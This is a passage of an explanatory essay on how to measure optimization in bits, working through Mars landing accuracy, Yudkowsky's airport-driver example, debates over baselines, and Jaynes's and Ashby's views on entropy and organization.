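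| Comparison set | Bits | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All of Mars | 21.8 | How precisely did the mission choose a place on the planet? |
| Pathfinder's ellipse | 8.1 | How much has landing on Mars improved since 1997? |
| Curiosity's ellipse before launch, 25 by 20 km | 3.3 | How much better is this than the plan for the previous rover? |
| Curiosity's later ellipse, 19.1 by 6.9 km | 1.4 | How much better is this than the accuracy the previous rover achieved? |
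| Perseverance's own forecast | Near 0 | Did the landing go as predicted? |

Even these comparisons depend on choices that are easy to overlook. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Lands on Mars* called Perseverance's landing zone almost ten times smaller than Curiosity's. That is true if Curiosity's ellipse is the one Mendeck and Craig's *Entry Guidance for the 2011 Mars Science Laboratory Mission* gave before launch. Compared with the later ellipse, the zone is only 2.6 times smaller. For Pathfinder, JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Landing Ellipses* (1997) gives an ellipse of 200 by 100 km, which would raise the score from 8.1 bits to 8.6. The shape of the baseline matters more. If Pathfinder's ellipse has a 99 per cent chance of containing the landing and the errors follow a bell curve, landings cluster near the centre, where Perseverance's ellipse lies. Pathfinder would then hit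 the smaller ellipse more often than the areas suggest, and the score drops by about 2.2 bits.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of steering. JPL's *Landing Accuracy on Mars* (2012) says that Curiosity's ellipse covered 7 per cent of the area of Phoenix's, an unsteered lander that reached Mars in 2008. This is a gain of 3.8 bits, but the two craft differed in more than their steering. To measure what steering added, engineers would have to simulate the same craft on the same arrival path with its guidance switched off. A small ellipse alone does not show that a craft can steer, since the unsteered OSIRIS-REx capsule had a final forecast ellipse of 324 km², smaller than the 393 km² planned for Curiosity before launch.

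Perseverance also chose its own landing point on the way down. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) describes how the craft found its position by matching landmarks in its camera images to a stored map, then selected the safest spot it could reach with its remaining fuel and flew there. It landed 5 m from that spot. Spaceflight Now's *NASA rover reaches Mars on mission in search for signs of past life* (2021) reported that the rover was about 1.7 km from the centre of the landing zone.

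If all points in Perseverance's landing ellipse are equally likely, landing within 1.7 km of the centre scores 2.1 bits, and landing within 5 m of the chosen spot scores 19 bits. The second score is too high because the craft chose a spot it could already reach, and by then most of the ellipse was out of reach.

One alternative is to measure what the map added. Futurism quoted NASA as saying that the older technique left an error of about 2 to 3 km in the craft's estimate of its position during entry. If the craft had been equally likely to land anywhere within that distance of its target, landing within 5 m scores between 17 and 18 bits. Another alternative is to use the engineers' prediction. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mission required a landing within 60 m of the chosen spot and that the engineers expected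 to come within 33 m. If every point within 33 m was equally likely, landing within 5 m scores 5.4 bits. This score measures only how much the landing beat the forecast, because the forecast already includes the steering.

Such accuracy mattered because much of the site was covered by cliffs, rocks and dunes that could trap a rover. If hazards filled half the ellipse, a craft landing at a random point inside it would be safe half the time. The landing would then score 1 bit against the ellipse if outcomes were ranked only by whether the rover was safe.

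## A friend who drives to the airport

The engineers who land a rover can simulate the whole descent, including the steering. A passenger in a car usually can't simulate the driver, but may still know where the car will end up. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a local friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took completely different roads.

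People usually predict things step by step, or with a formula that skips the steps. If someone turns a coin over every minute, we know at once which side will face up after a hundred minutes, and the same rule tells us which side will face up at every minute in between. The passenger, however, can predict only the destination. To do this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. He doesn't need to know any of the streets, or even where the drive starts.

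One unimpressed commenter compared the drive to a pinball machine, where nobody can calculate the bounces but everyone knows that the ball will fall into the hole at the bottom. Another replied that someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out from that alone that the ball will reach the hole. The passenger can't work out from his probabilities for each turn that the car will reach the airport, because he also has to know that the friend is trying to get there. But this difference depends on who is predicting. Someone with a map who knew how likely the friend was to take each road at each junction could work out the arrival in the same way.

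### Ten junctions

Suppose the drive passes ten junctions with a choice of three roads at each, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. Routes that reach the airport in time rank high, and all others tie at the bottom. The baseline is a driver who picks a road at random at every junction. If only one route works, arriving in time scores log₂ 59,049, or 15.8 bits. If any road will do at five of the junctions because the roads soon rejoin, 3⁵ = 243 routes work and the score falls to 7.9 bits.

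"At random" need not mean that all three roads are equally likely. Suppose people who drive around aimlessly go straight 80 per cent of the time, left 10 per cent and right 10 per cent. If only one route reaches the airport, the score now also depends on how many turns that route has.

| The route that works | Bits, all roads equally likely | Bits, 80% straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at all ten junctions | 15.8 | 3.2 |
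| Straight on at eight, a turn at two | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| A turn at all ten | 15.8 | 33.2 |

### Forgetting the driver

Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, uses the drive in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) to explain Yudkowsky's measure. He finds the baseline artificial because it doesn't match the passenger's beliefs. If we drew possible drives from those beliefs, the turns would look random, but almost every drive would end at the airport. For a passenger who is 99 per cent sure of arriving, the arrival would then count as only 0.01 bits of optimization.

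When only one route works, the turns can look random even though arrival is nearly certain. Suppose the passenger thinks each of the 59,049 routes is equally likely to be the one that works, and is 99 per cent sure that the friend will take the working route. Each turn then has a probability of 1/3, as it does for the random driver. But the passenger expects the friend to turn left where left leads to the airport, whereas the random driver's turns are unrelated to the layout of the city. We get the baseline by keeping the passenger's beliefs about the city and about the turns, and dropping the connection between them.

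This works because we already know that the driver chooses the turns. Demski accepts that it is often clear how to forget about an agent while keeping our other beliefs fixed, but he suspects that a general procedure would first need an "agency detector" to identify the agent. He therefore sees Yudkowsky's measure as a way to check agents we have already found, not to find them.

Even in the driver example, it isn't obvious where to draw the circle. If a navigation app reads out the turns, forgetting the friend's knowledge of the city makes no difference unless we forget the app as well. Some of the passenger's other beliefs also depend on the friend's skill. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't have got into the car without being confident of arriving. So a passenger who forgets about the friend's skill but remembers getting in still has good evidence that the friend can drive to the airport.

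A wiki page called *Optimizer* offers a test for where to draw the circle. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the region is responsible. But replacing the driver with someone asleep and emptying the fuel tank both stop the car from arriving, so this test doesn't separate the driver from the fuel. Flint's observation that a microscopic change to a robot's memory can give it a new destination helps distinguish them. A tiny change in the driver's brain might send the car to the railway station, which a tiny change in the fuel almost certainly wouldn't do.

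Altair, commenting on *Meaning and Agency*, found it less strange to imagine deleting an optimizer. When he admires a friend's competence, he pictures what a typical person would do in the same situation and measures the difference. But if nine in ten residents would get to the airport in time, the friend's drive scores 0.15 bits against a typical person and 15.8 against a random driver. Altair also suggested comparing the actual course of events with every possible course. The average would still include the optimizer, but the other possibilities would far outweigh it. This avoids the circularity, though he acknowledged that it requires a measure over all possible courses of events. He thought optimization was meaningful only relative to some such expectation.

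Demski's own proposal does without the random driver. He says that Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if learning that Bob gives X a probability of p leads her to give it the same probability:

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = p") = p

He extends this to choices. Alice sees Bob as an agent pursuing some goal if, on learning what Bob would choose, she would choose the same thing for the sake of that goal. The passenger would have a one-in-three chance of picking the right road himself, but if he learned that the friend would turn left, he would pick left too. The passenger can keep all his actual beliefs, including his confidence in the friend.

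Endorsement is either yes or no, so it doesn't give a number of bits. Demski tried to recover degrees by asking whose choice Alice would still follow after hearing someone else's. He expected this to rank advisers consistently, but a commenter found a counterexample in which three advisers help someone guess a hidden coin. Y is wrong 25% of the time, Z is wrong 1% of the time, and X reveals only whether Z is wrong. The guesser would follow Z over Y, and Y over X because X alone gives no information about the coin. But the guesser wouldn't always follow Z over X, because when X reveals that Z is wrong, it is better to guess the opposite of what Z says.

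A more serious problem is that Alice endorses only those who choose at least as well as she does. If she plays better chess than Bob, she won't copy his moves. Altair objected that children are plainly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. Similarly, a passenger who knew a better route wouldn't follow the driver's turns, even if they also led to the airport. Demski answered that children surprise him in pursuing their own goals, and that one can also judge from a more limited set of beliefs, such as those of someone with less time or data. The passenger would then set aside his knowledge of the streets. Setting aside the streets is easier than forgetting the driver, because the passenger doesn't have to find an agent first, but he still has to decide how much to forget.

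### When a destination beats a list of turns

*Measuring Optimization Power* also includes a condition for treating something as an optimizer at all. Saying what a mind wants, and how good it is at getting it, must make the total description of events shorter. The claims that there is a mind, that it has a certain goal and that it has a certain power all add length to the description, so the better predictions they allow must save more length than they add.

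Suppose the car could be heading for any of 1,024 places and we already have a map. Naming the airport takes 10 bits. If 243 routes reach it, specifying the one the friend took takes another 7.9 bits, for a total of 17.9. A list of the ten turns takes 15.8 bits, so after one drive the list is shorter. But if the friend then drives to the airport from a different starting point, again past ten junctions with 243 working routes, the two lists take 31.7 bits and the description that names the airport takes 25.8.

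On each drive, knowing the destination saves 15.8 − 7.9 = 7.9 bits, which is the arrival's score when 243 routes work. The score therefore measures how much the goal shortens the description of a drive, not counting the bits needed to state the goal. Finding a shorter description that doesn't mention a goal lowers the score, because that description replaces the random driver as the baseline. If the friend always starts from the same house and takes the same ten turns, one 15.8-bit list of turns describes every drive, and mentioning the airport only makes the description longer.

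Yudkowsky separately requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. He expects optimization to be the better explanation when we can disturb a system in ways that make its next steps unpredictable but leave its final outcome predictable. A road closure, for example, makes the expected list of turns wrong, but the friend finds another way to the airport. Yudkowsky calls this criterion epistemic, meaning that it depends on what the observer knows and can work out. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict the drive by modeling the friend's brain like the parts of a machine, without referring to the goal of reaching the airport.

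We can use the condition to decide when to adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) summarizes his account. One can predict a system from the laws of physics, from what somebody designed it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. The last is the intentional stance, and it works on people, chess programs and, in a small way, thermostats. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way is a true believer, and that no further fact settles whether its beliefs are real.

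Dennett tested this on imaginary Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. In his original essay, a woman hears on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation and cannot see how the human managed without one. Dennett thought the Martians would be missing something real. He developed the idea in "Real Patterns" (1991), where a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anybody has found it.

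From similar cases, Yudkowsky concludes that a mind that can predict the driver mechanically has no reason to speak of optimization, while Dennett concludes that the pattern of drives ending at the airport is there even if some observers don't need it. Both can be right, because a description's length doesn't depend on who reads it, but its usefulness does. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, although how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective matter. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes the same approach mathematically and examines what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent.

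The stance can also be useful when it predicts nothing new. *Agency is not a natural kind*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that agency is a way people summarize many other facts about how a system makes decisions. In the comments, its author recalls the physicist Leo Szilard telling workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that is trying to kick them. The image made them careful, although physics predicts uranium's behavior far better. A commenter questions the essay's standard, arguing that on a common philosophical view any concept useful in science is a natural kind, so agency would qualify just as well as many concepts in biology do.

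### Someone who knows everything

The most direct attack on using an observer's expectations came in 2023 from Garrett, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, who found it odd that learning how an agent works should make its results less optimized. By that reasoning, anyone who wrote an optimization algorithm would no longer have one, because they would know where it was going to end up. Altair replied that the observer only has to suppose that there is no optimizer, not believe it. Knowing more makes the result subjectively less surprising but doesn't make the system objectively less of an optimizer. The response was that nothing will ever be an optimizer to someone who knows everything.

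Garrett compared this to defining an atom by how much better we predict the world if we suppose it is there. Such a test might detect atoms, but it seems unlikely to lead to an atomic theory. Altair answered that the number of bits measures optimization but doesn't define it, just as objects have length but "a thing that has length" isn't the definition of an object.

This reply is a good defence of the definition of optimization as a move up an ordering, since a car that reaches the airport makes that move whatever the passenger knows. It is a weaker defence of the number of bits. Another commenter thought that length belongs to the world and the number of bits to an observer's picture of it. Length also depends on a choice of unit, but a single factor converts every length from metres to feet, while no single factor converts every score from one baseline to another. A drive with ten turns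 scores the same as a drive straight on if the baseline treats all roads as equally likely, but ten times as much if the baseline is drivers who prefer to go straight on.

Another example from the discussion distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that the objection conflates. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room and believes the room would have only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. Learning in advance that the robot will succeed doesn't change the score, because the baseline is the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot. Becoming more certain that the room would have stayed untidy does raise the score.

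But someone who knows everything would also know how the room would have turned out without the robot. If it would have been tidy anyway, the baseline probability is 1 and the robot scores zero. If it would have stayed untidy, the probability is 0 and the robot's score is infinite. So complete knowledge leaves only these two scores, but the objection is wrong to claim that it makes every optimizer disappear.

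Intermediate scores return if the baseline is itself random. Suppose we replace the friend with someone who rolls a fair die at every junction. A person who knows every street, and everything about the friend, still gives this driver a 1/59,049 chance of finding the one working route, unless they can also predict the die. The 15.8 bits still depend on the decision to compare the friend with a die, but they don't measure anyone's ignorance of the friend or the city.

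### A taco in Berkeley and in a desert

The taco example comes from the same discussion. The commenter began with two buttons, one that gives whoever presses it the best possible world and one that gives them a taco. If all possible worlds count equally, pressing the first button scores vastly more, although both take a single push. The commenter thought that a measure of optimization should reflect both how highly the result ranks and how hard it is to reach.

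A baseline that accounts for the surroundings seems to help, but it can still give a high score for an easy act. Suppose an aimless walker has a one-in-four chance of coming across a taco within an hour in Berkeley and a one-in-a-million chance in the desert. Getting one then scores 2 bits in Berkeley and 20 in the desert. Someone who packs a taco and eats it in the desert also scores 20 bits, even though they only had to open a bag. The commenter made a similar point about a bottle of water, which is trivial to pick up from the table but extremely hard to make out of matter in thermal equilibrium (matter that has settled into a uniform state with no energy left to use).

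We can correct the score by giving the aimless walker the same bag. The walker's chance of eating a taco then goes up, and the score falls. But packing the taco may have been the clever part, and the corrected score no longer counts it. As with the navigation app, we have to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the surroundings.

The commenter thought that finding the default distribution was nearly the whole problem, and expected the right one to depend on both the world and an observer's picture of it. Another participant suggested running a controlled experiment instead of imagining other worlds, recording what happens to the room with the robot and then, from the same starting state, without it. For the taco, we could send a thousand walkers into the desert and count how many find one. Their success rate would be a fact about the world, but we must first decide whether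 they wander at random or look for food, and what is in their bags. So the distribution can be easy to find once somebody has chosen the replacement.

The commenter who raised the taco noted that physics has a similar unresolved problem. If entropy reflects an observer's uncertainty, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes held, then ice seems to melt because we become less certain of its state, which can't be right. Altair hopes that Kolmogorov complexity, which comes up later with a run of coin flips, will provide a measure that doesn't depend on the observer.

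### The driver's own options

One can ask what else the driver could have done, instead of what would happen without the driver. In 2012, when Altair was trying to specify the world without an optimizer, a commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that affects the world only through a network cable, this means treating every signal it could send as equally likely. For a person, the signals could be the nerve impulses travelling down the spinal cord. The commenter wanted to separate skill from physical power, since being paralysed or locked in a prison cell limits what a person's signals can achieve but doesn't make the person less intelligent.

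Altair objected that forest fires and natural selection, both of which he considered to be optimization, have no clear list of outputs. He also argued that treating every option as equally likely makes sense if all we know is how many there are, but we usually know more. His other objection was that random outputs can do a lot of damage. A car with random controls jerks about and hits things, whereas a car with no driver stays where it is. The commenter replied that making a decision means treating all one's options equally, and that it is unclear what it would mean to give one option half the weight of another.

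Even when every option gets equal weight, the score depends on what counts as one option. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* raised this with the example of a child picking up an object, who would do better than an adult who had to choose the force in each muscle. If the driver's options are the three roads at each junction, the one working route scores 15.8 bits. The options could also be movements of the steering wheel. Suppose the driver makes 100 steering decisions on the way to each junction, with three options each time and only one that keeps the car on the road. Arriving then takes 1,010 correct choices and scores about 1,600 bits, 99 per cent of them for staying on the road.

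Another commenter pointed out that if brain damage causes paralysis, the lost signals drop out of the list of options, but if nerve damage causes it, they stay in. The measured skill therefore depends on where the damage is. We can check this with the car. Suppose the only working route has five right turns and five junctions where the driver goes straight on.

| Fault | Random driver's chance of taking the route | Bits for taking it |
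|---|---|---|
| None | 1/59,049 | 15.8 |
| In the car: steering left makes it go straight on | 32/59,049 | 10.8 |
| In the driver: unable to choose left | 1/1,024 | 10.0 |

All three drivers make the same turns and arrive at the same place. Both faults lower the score because they stop the random driver from making some of the wrong turns. The comparison with one's own options therefore doesn't fully separate skill from disability. But the commenter who proposed it accepted the difference between the two faults in order to distinguish skill from power.

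A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how optimization differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimization in a single domain. A rich traveller who takes a taxi and a poor one who finds the route alone both reach the airport, so they score the same if the baseline is a random position in the city. Their scores differ if the baseline is a random choice among each traveller's options. If the rich traveller can call a taxi, walk or stay at home, and only the taxi gets there in time, choosing it scores 1.6 bits. The poor traveller, who has to choose the right road out of three ten times, scores 15.8 bits.

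This fits the idea that money replaces skill. But a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that the line between money and skill can be a matter of convention. We usually think of wealth as outside a person and intelligence as inside, so we expect moving someone to new surroundings to change only their wealth. But if a person needs a certain drug to think clearly, the drug could count as part of their wealth or part of their intelligence.

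### Described as optimizing

In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* (2026), Stewart Leland Jansen asked whether an accepted threshold separates systems that people describe as optimizing from those that really are agents, or whether the distinction depends on the observer. The reply was that this is still an open research question, but that a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches its target, much as in Flint's definition. It compared AlphaGo, which always tries to win at Go, with a language model that has had only basic training on text and will do radically different things if someone changes the prompt. Jansen concluded that the distinction is probably a matter of degree.

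To apply this standard to the drive, we can start the friend from different houses, close some roads and count how often the friend reaches the airport. But we still have to choose the houses and the roads. A bus driver who knows only the airport route would arrive from every stop along it and might get lost anywhere else. If we test only starts from those stops, the bus driver does as well as the friend who knows the whole city.

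## A switch that is set and the heat it gives off

The friend who drives to the airport also burns petrol and warms the air, but the ranking of routes ignores both. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that optimization depends on ignoring some things in this way. He imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world survives (1) or not (0). Someone then forces it to 1, wherever it was before. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so the switch's one bit of uncertainty has to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space.

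The world's physical entropy has not gone down. But people care about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world has improved by their ranking.

Yudkowsky treats his score as a kind of entropy, measured relative to a ranking. If there are N equally likely states, the score is log₂ N minus log₂ of the number of states in the target set. The first term is the entropy for an observer who knows nothing about the state, and the second is the entropy for one who knows only that it lies in the target set. The score can rise while physical entropy stays the same or grows, if uncertainty moves from variables that affect the ranking to variables that don't.

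### Two bits and a swap

We can model this with two bits, the switch and a heat bit. The heat bit is 1 if no photon has left and 0 if one has. At the start, the switch is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the heat bit is certainly 1. The operation swaps the values of the two bits.

| Start | Probability | End |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 0, heat bit 1 | 1/2 | Switch 1, heat bit 0 |
| Switch 1, heat bit 1 | 1/2 | Switch 1, heat bit 1 |

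The swap raises the probability that the switch is 1 from 1/2 to 1. The heat bit was certain to be 1 and is now equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pair has one bit of entropy before and after the swap, and the probability that both bits are 1 stays at 1/2.

Whether the swap counts as optimization depends on the ranking. The next table gives the average score before and after the swap, with a baseline in which all four combinations of the two bits are equally likely.

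| What the ranking favours | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switch at 1, with ties broken in favour of heat bit 1 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| As many 1s as possible | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Both bits at 1, all other states tied | 1 | 1 |
| Heat bit at 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heat bit at 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A commenter on the essay asked whether another mind might see the same event as a "photon maximiser" hitting the switch by accident. The last row gives such a mind's ranking, which gains half a bit on average, exactly as much as the ranking by the switch. However, the swap always sets the switch but sends out a photon only half the time. Someone who wanted photons would have done better to flip the heat bit and leave the switch alone. The operation is therefore some evidence about what its designer wanted, although it doesn't show which variable anyone ought to care about.

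### Why a reversible rule cannot improve things on average

A second swap restores both bits to their original values, so the operation is reversible. Suppose a system has N states, each with probability 1/N, and changes by a reversible rule. Each state then has exactly one predecessor, and after one step it has its predecessor's probability, 1/N. The distribution therefore does not change, and neither does the probability of any target set or the average score under any ordering.

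Across the four combinations of the two bits, the swap changes the switch from 0 to 1 once, changes it from 1 to 0 once, and leaves it alone twice. It helps in Yudkowsky's example only because the heat bit always starts at 1. A bit with a known value therefore works like fuel, and one swap uses it up. Setting a hundred unknown switches takes a hundred such bits. The Earth gets its supply from the Sun, because it receives energy as visible light and radiates it as roughly twenty times as many infrared photons, which have far more possible arrangements.

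The same reasoning limits what any reversible operation can guarantee. If a system with N states could start in any of M of them, it could end in any of M distinct states. The target must therefore contain at least M states for the operation to be certain of hitting it, so the operation can guarantee at most log₂ N − log₂ M bits. For the switch and the heat bit, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. For a 100-bit memory with 60 unknown bits, it is 100 − 60 = 40 bits.

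Yudkowsky remarks that if our preferences didn't divide the world into things we care about and everything else, the second law would prevent us from ever optimizing. In the 100-bit memory, for example, someone who will accept only one exact arrangement of all 100 bits has at best a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of getting it, or about one in a billion billion.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The ranking that uses the heat bit to break ties depends on every detail of the state, yet the swap still produces an improvement under that ranking, from 1.21 to 1.5 bits. Detailed preferences rule out a guarantee of reaching the best state, but the outcome can still improve if the possible starting states are not already the best ones.

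Yudkowsky also warns against "maxentropy preferences", by which he seems to mean a ranking that scatters the good states without any pattern. Under such a ranking, a simple operation like the swap is as likely to make things worse as better. Some reversible rule would still take the possible starting states to the top of the ranking, but a description of that rule might be about as long as the ranking itself. The difficulty then has little to do with the second law and lies in finding an operation that anyone could carry out.

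### Ergodic systems

A system is ergodic if, in the long run, the share of time it spends in each region of its state space equals that region's share of the total volume. The loop of eight states described earlier is a simple example. Its long-run average score is 1.09 bits, whichever state it starts from. With very many states and no ties, the average is 1.44 bits.

*Defining optimization* presents ergodic systems as a difficulty because the laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, yet we regularly see things that look like optimization. It answers, as it does for the loop, that optimization may be temporary.

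"Temporary" can mean a very long time. An ergodic system spends 1/2ᵇ of its time in a target set that scores b bits. Suppose a box contains 100 molecules and the target is to have them all in the left half, which scores 100 bits. Even if the molecules switched to a completely new arrangement a trillion times a second, they would all be in the left half only about once in 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. If someone pushes them there with a piston and locks it, the average over all time for the piston, the box and everything else together stays the same, but that doesn't matter to anyone using the box.

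### Jaynes on the entropy of a crystal

Physicists met a similar problem long before agent foundations. J. Willard Gibbs defined entropy in terms of a probability distribution over microstates, each of which specifies the exact position and velocity of every particle. In an isolated system this entropy never changes, because the system's motion preserves volume in phase space. McGlynn (2025) reports that this constancy still troubles students and teachers, and that it led to coarse-graining, which groups microstates into cells and ignores differences within a cell.

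Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, rejected coarse-graining because the entropy increase it produces comes from the way somebody drew the cells. He instead derived the second law from the constant volume. An experimenter who controls only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, cannot choose the microstate, which may lie anywhere in a region of volume W₀. During the experiment, the laws of mechanics carry this region into another of the same volume. For the experiment to give the same observed result every time, the whole new region must fit inside the set of microstates that show this result, so that set's volume W′ must be at least W₀. Since entropy is proportional to log W, it cannot fall in any process that the experimenter can reproduce. This is the same argument as the one about M starting states, with volumes in place of numbers.

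The argument assumes that the system starts in complete thermal equilibrium. Jaynes illustrates the need for this assumption with the spin echo, an experiment by Erwin Hahn in which atomic spins show no net magnetization and then develop a large one, seemingly by themselves. They can do this because Hahn's earlier treatment left them in a very unusual microstate. An observer who didn't know their history would expect almost any other result.

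Jaynes then argues that a physical object has no single entropy. His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt. In one set of experiments, the physicist works with its temperature, pressure and volume. In another, on the same crystal, the physicist works with its temperature, one component of strain (how far the crystal is deformed) and one component of electric polarization. The entropy is a different function in each case, so it makes no sense to ask for the crystal's entropy without naming the variables.

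If we fix the position and velocity of every atom, only one microstate remains. In a count of microstates, the entropy is then the logarithm of 1, which is zero, for every state of the crystal. Taking every variable into account therefore doesn't give us the true entropy.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, calls the set of microstates compatible with the chosen variables a "reference class" and says entropy measures the size of this class. Two experimenters can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong.

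In the paradox of the title, two gases in separate halves of a container mix when someone removes the partition. If the gases are different, the entropy rises by an amount that doesn't depend on how different they are, but if they are the same, it doesn't rise. For equal amounts of two different gases, the increase is one bit per molecule, the information needed to say which half the molecule came from.

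To show that this has physical consequences, Jaynes imagines that argon consists of two kinds of atom that nobody can tell apart today. In the next century, chemists discover an element, Whifnium, that lets one kind through and blocks the other. Before the discovery, physicists say that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged, and all their measurements agree. Afterward, they say that mixing a sample of one kind with a sample of the other raises the entropy, although every atom may follow exactly the path it would have followed before the discovery.

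They can also get work out of the difference. A Whifnium piston blocks one kind of argon, which pushes the piston as it expands. For one mole of argon in total, half of each kind, at 300 kelvin, this yields about 865 joules. A second piston, made of another new element that blocks only the other kind, yields the same amount. The total of about 1,730 joules equals the temperature times the entropy of mixing, as thermodynamics predicts.

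An observer who has never heard of Whifnium would think this broke the second law, because the argon seems unchanged while heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work. Someone who watches only the switch in the two-bit model is in the same position, because the switch loses a bit of entropy and nothing else seems to change. Jaynes recommends looking for a missed variable whenever the law appears to be violated. He adds that a third observer who could split one kind of argon further might fool the second, and so on without end.

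Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, agree that a system has many entropies, and that whether to treat its particles as distinguishable depends on the resolution of the experiment. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also interprets entropy as ignorance rather than disorder, and connects this ignorance to the work one can extract when gases mix.

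But the interpretation remains in dispute. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy, which is a property of an individual system and not of a probability distribution, and argues that this is the entropy that matches thermodynamic entropy when a system is out of equilibrium. *Entropy and knowledge*, a page meant to correct myths about entropy, objects to the idea that only a collection of identically prepared systems can have an entropy. Both arguments count against treating entropy as a state of somebody's mind. They are weaker against the claim about variables, because Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the volume of all microstates that look the same on a large scale, and someone has to specify what counts as looking the same.

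### Ashby on organization

In *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962), W. Ross Ashby had argued for a similar relativity in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. He held that a system's organization depends partly on the observer's viewpoint. The parts of a system are organized if they constrain one another, so that some combinations of their states don't occur. To call this a constraint, an observer has to suppose that the missing combinations were possible. For example, if two lamps are always both on or both off, an observer who lists four combinations sees that two never occur. Someone who thinks of the pair as one lamp with two bulbs lists only on and off, and finds no constraint.

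Ashby saw that this allows measured organization to increase without any change in the system. One can measure organization by redundancy, 1 − H/Hₘₐₓ, where H is the system's entropy and Hₘₐₓ is the largest entropy its list of states allows. If H is 2 bits and the list contains eight states, Hₘₐₓ is 3 bits and the redundancy is 1/3. If someone extends the list to sixteen states that the system could in principle occupy, Hₘₐₓ becomes 4 bits and the redundancy rises to 1/2, although the system behaves as before. In a 1961 handout quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby therefore counted an increase in redundancy as organization only if it came from a fall in H.

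This rule deals with longer lists, but it doesn't determine which variables belong in the description. In the two-bit model, the switch's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, the heat bit's entropy rises from 0 to 1, and the entropy of the pair stays at 1. Gershenson and Heylighen similarly argue in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear to organize itself at one level of detail and disorganize itself at another.

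Ashby also argued in his 1962 paper that nothing really organizes itself, and *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarizes the argument. Ashby uses "organization" here to mean the rule that takes each state of a system to the next. If the rule seems to change with the state, there is really one larger rule that stays the same. If something outside the system changes the rule, the system hasn't organized itself, and including that thing in the system again gives one fixed rule. Similarly, the switch by itself goes from an uncertain state to 1, but the switch and the heat bit together only permute their joint states.

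Elsewhere Ashby claimed that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one goes to equilibrium, and that in doing so it selects. This resembles Dovetail's view that attractors optimize. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls Ashby's claim an overstatement, because chaotic mechanical systems without friction can wander over nearly all of their phase space and never settle.

### How subjective is the choice?

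Entropy is still objective once the variables are chosen. If the physicist chooses temperature and pressure for the Rochelle salt, the difference in entropy between two of its states follows from measurements of heat, and a colleague who prefers strain and polarization will get the same answer when using temperature and pressure. Jaynes compares entropy with the number of fish someone can catch, which depends on what that person knows about fish but is still an objective fact. He also describes W₀ both as the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and as the experimenter's degree of control over it. Control depends on whether the laboratory has the right equipment, such as a Whifnium piston, and not on what anyone there believes.

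The choice of variables is not arbitrary either. *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems* (2015) observes that most interesting systems have more than one reasonable state space, and that the choice between them depends partly on what we want to predict and explain. Some choices plainly fail to serve that purpose. For example, a physicist who leaves out the difference between the two kinds of argon will predict that an apparatus delivers no work when it actually delivers 1,730 joules.

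The comparison with optimization partly holds. If we choose the switch as the variable and specify that it starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, the swap raises its chance of being 1 from 1/2 to 1, and even someone who cares only about photons has to agree. But Jaynes's variables are the ones an experimenter can observe and control, while Yudkowsky's are the ones somebody cares about, and these have no experimental counterpart to the Whifnium piston. Two people can agree about the probability of every combination of the switch and the heat bit, and about how much work anyone could extract, and still disagree about whether the swap made anything better.

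## A bottle cap and the comparison with its absence

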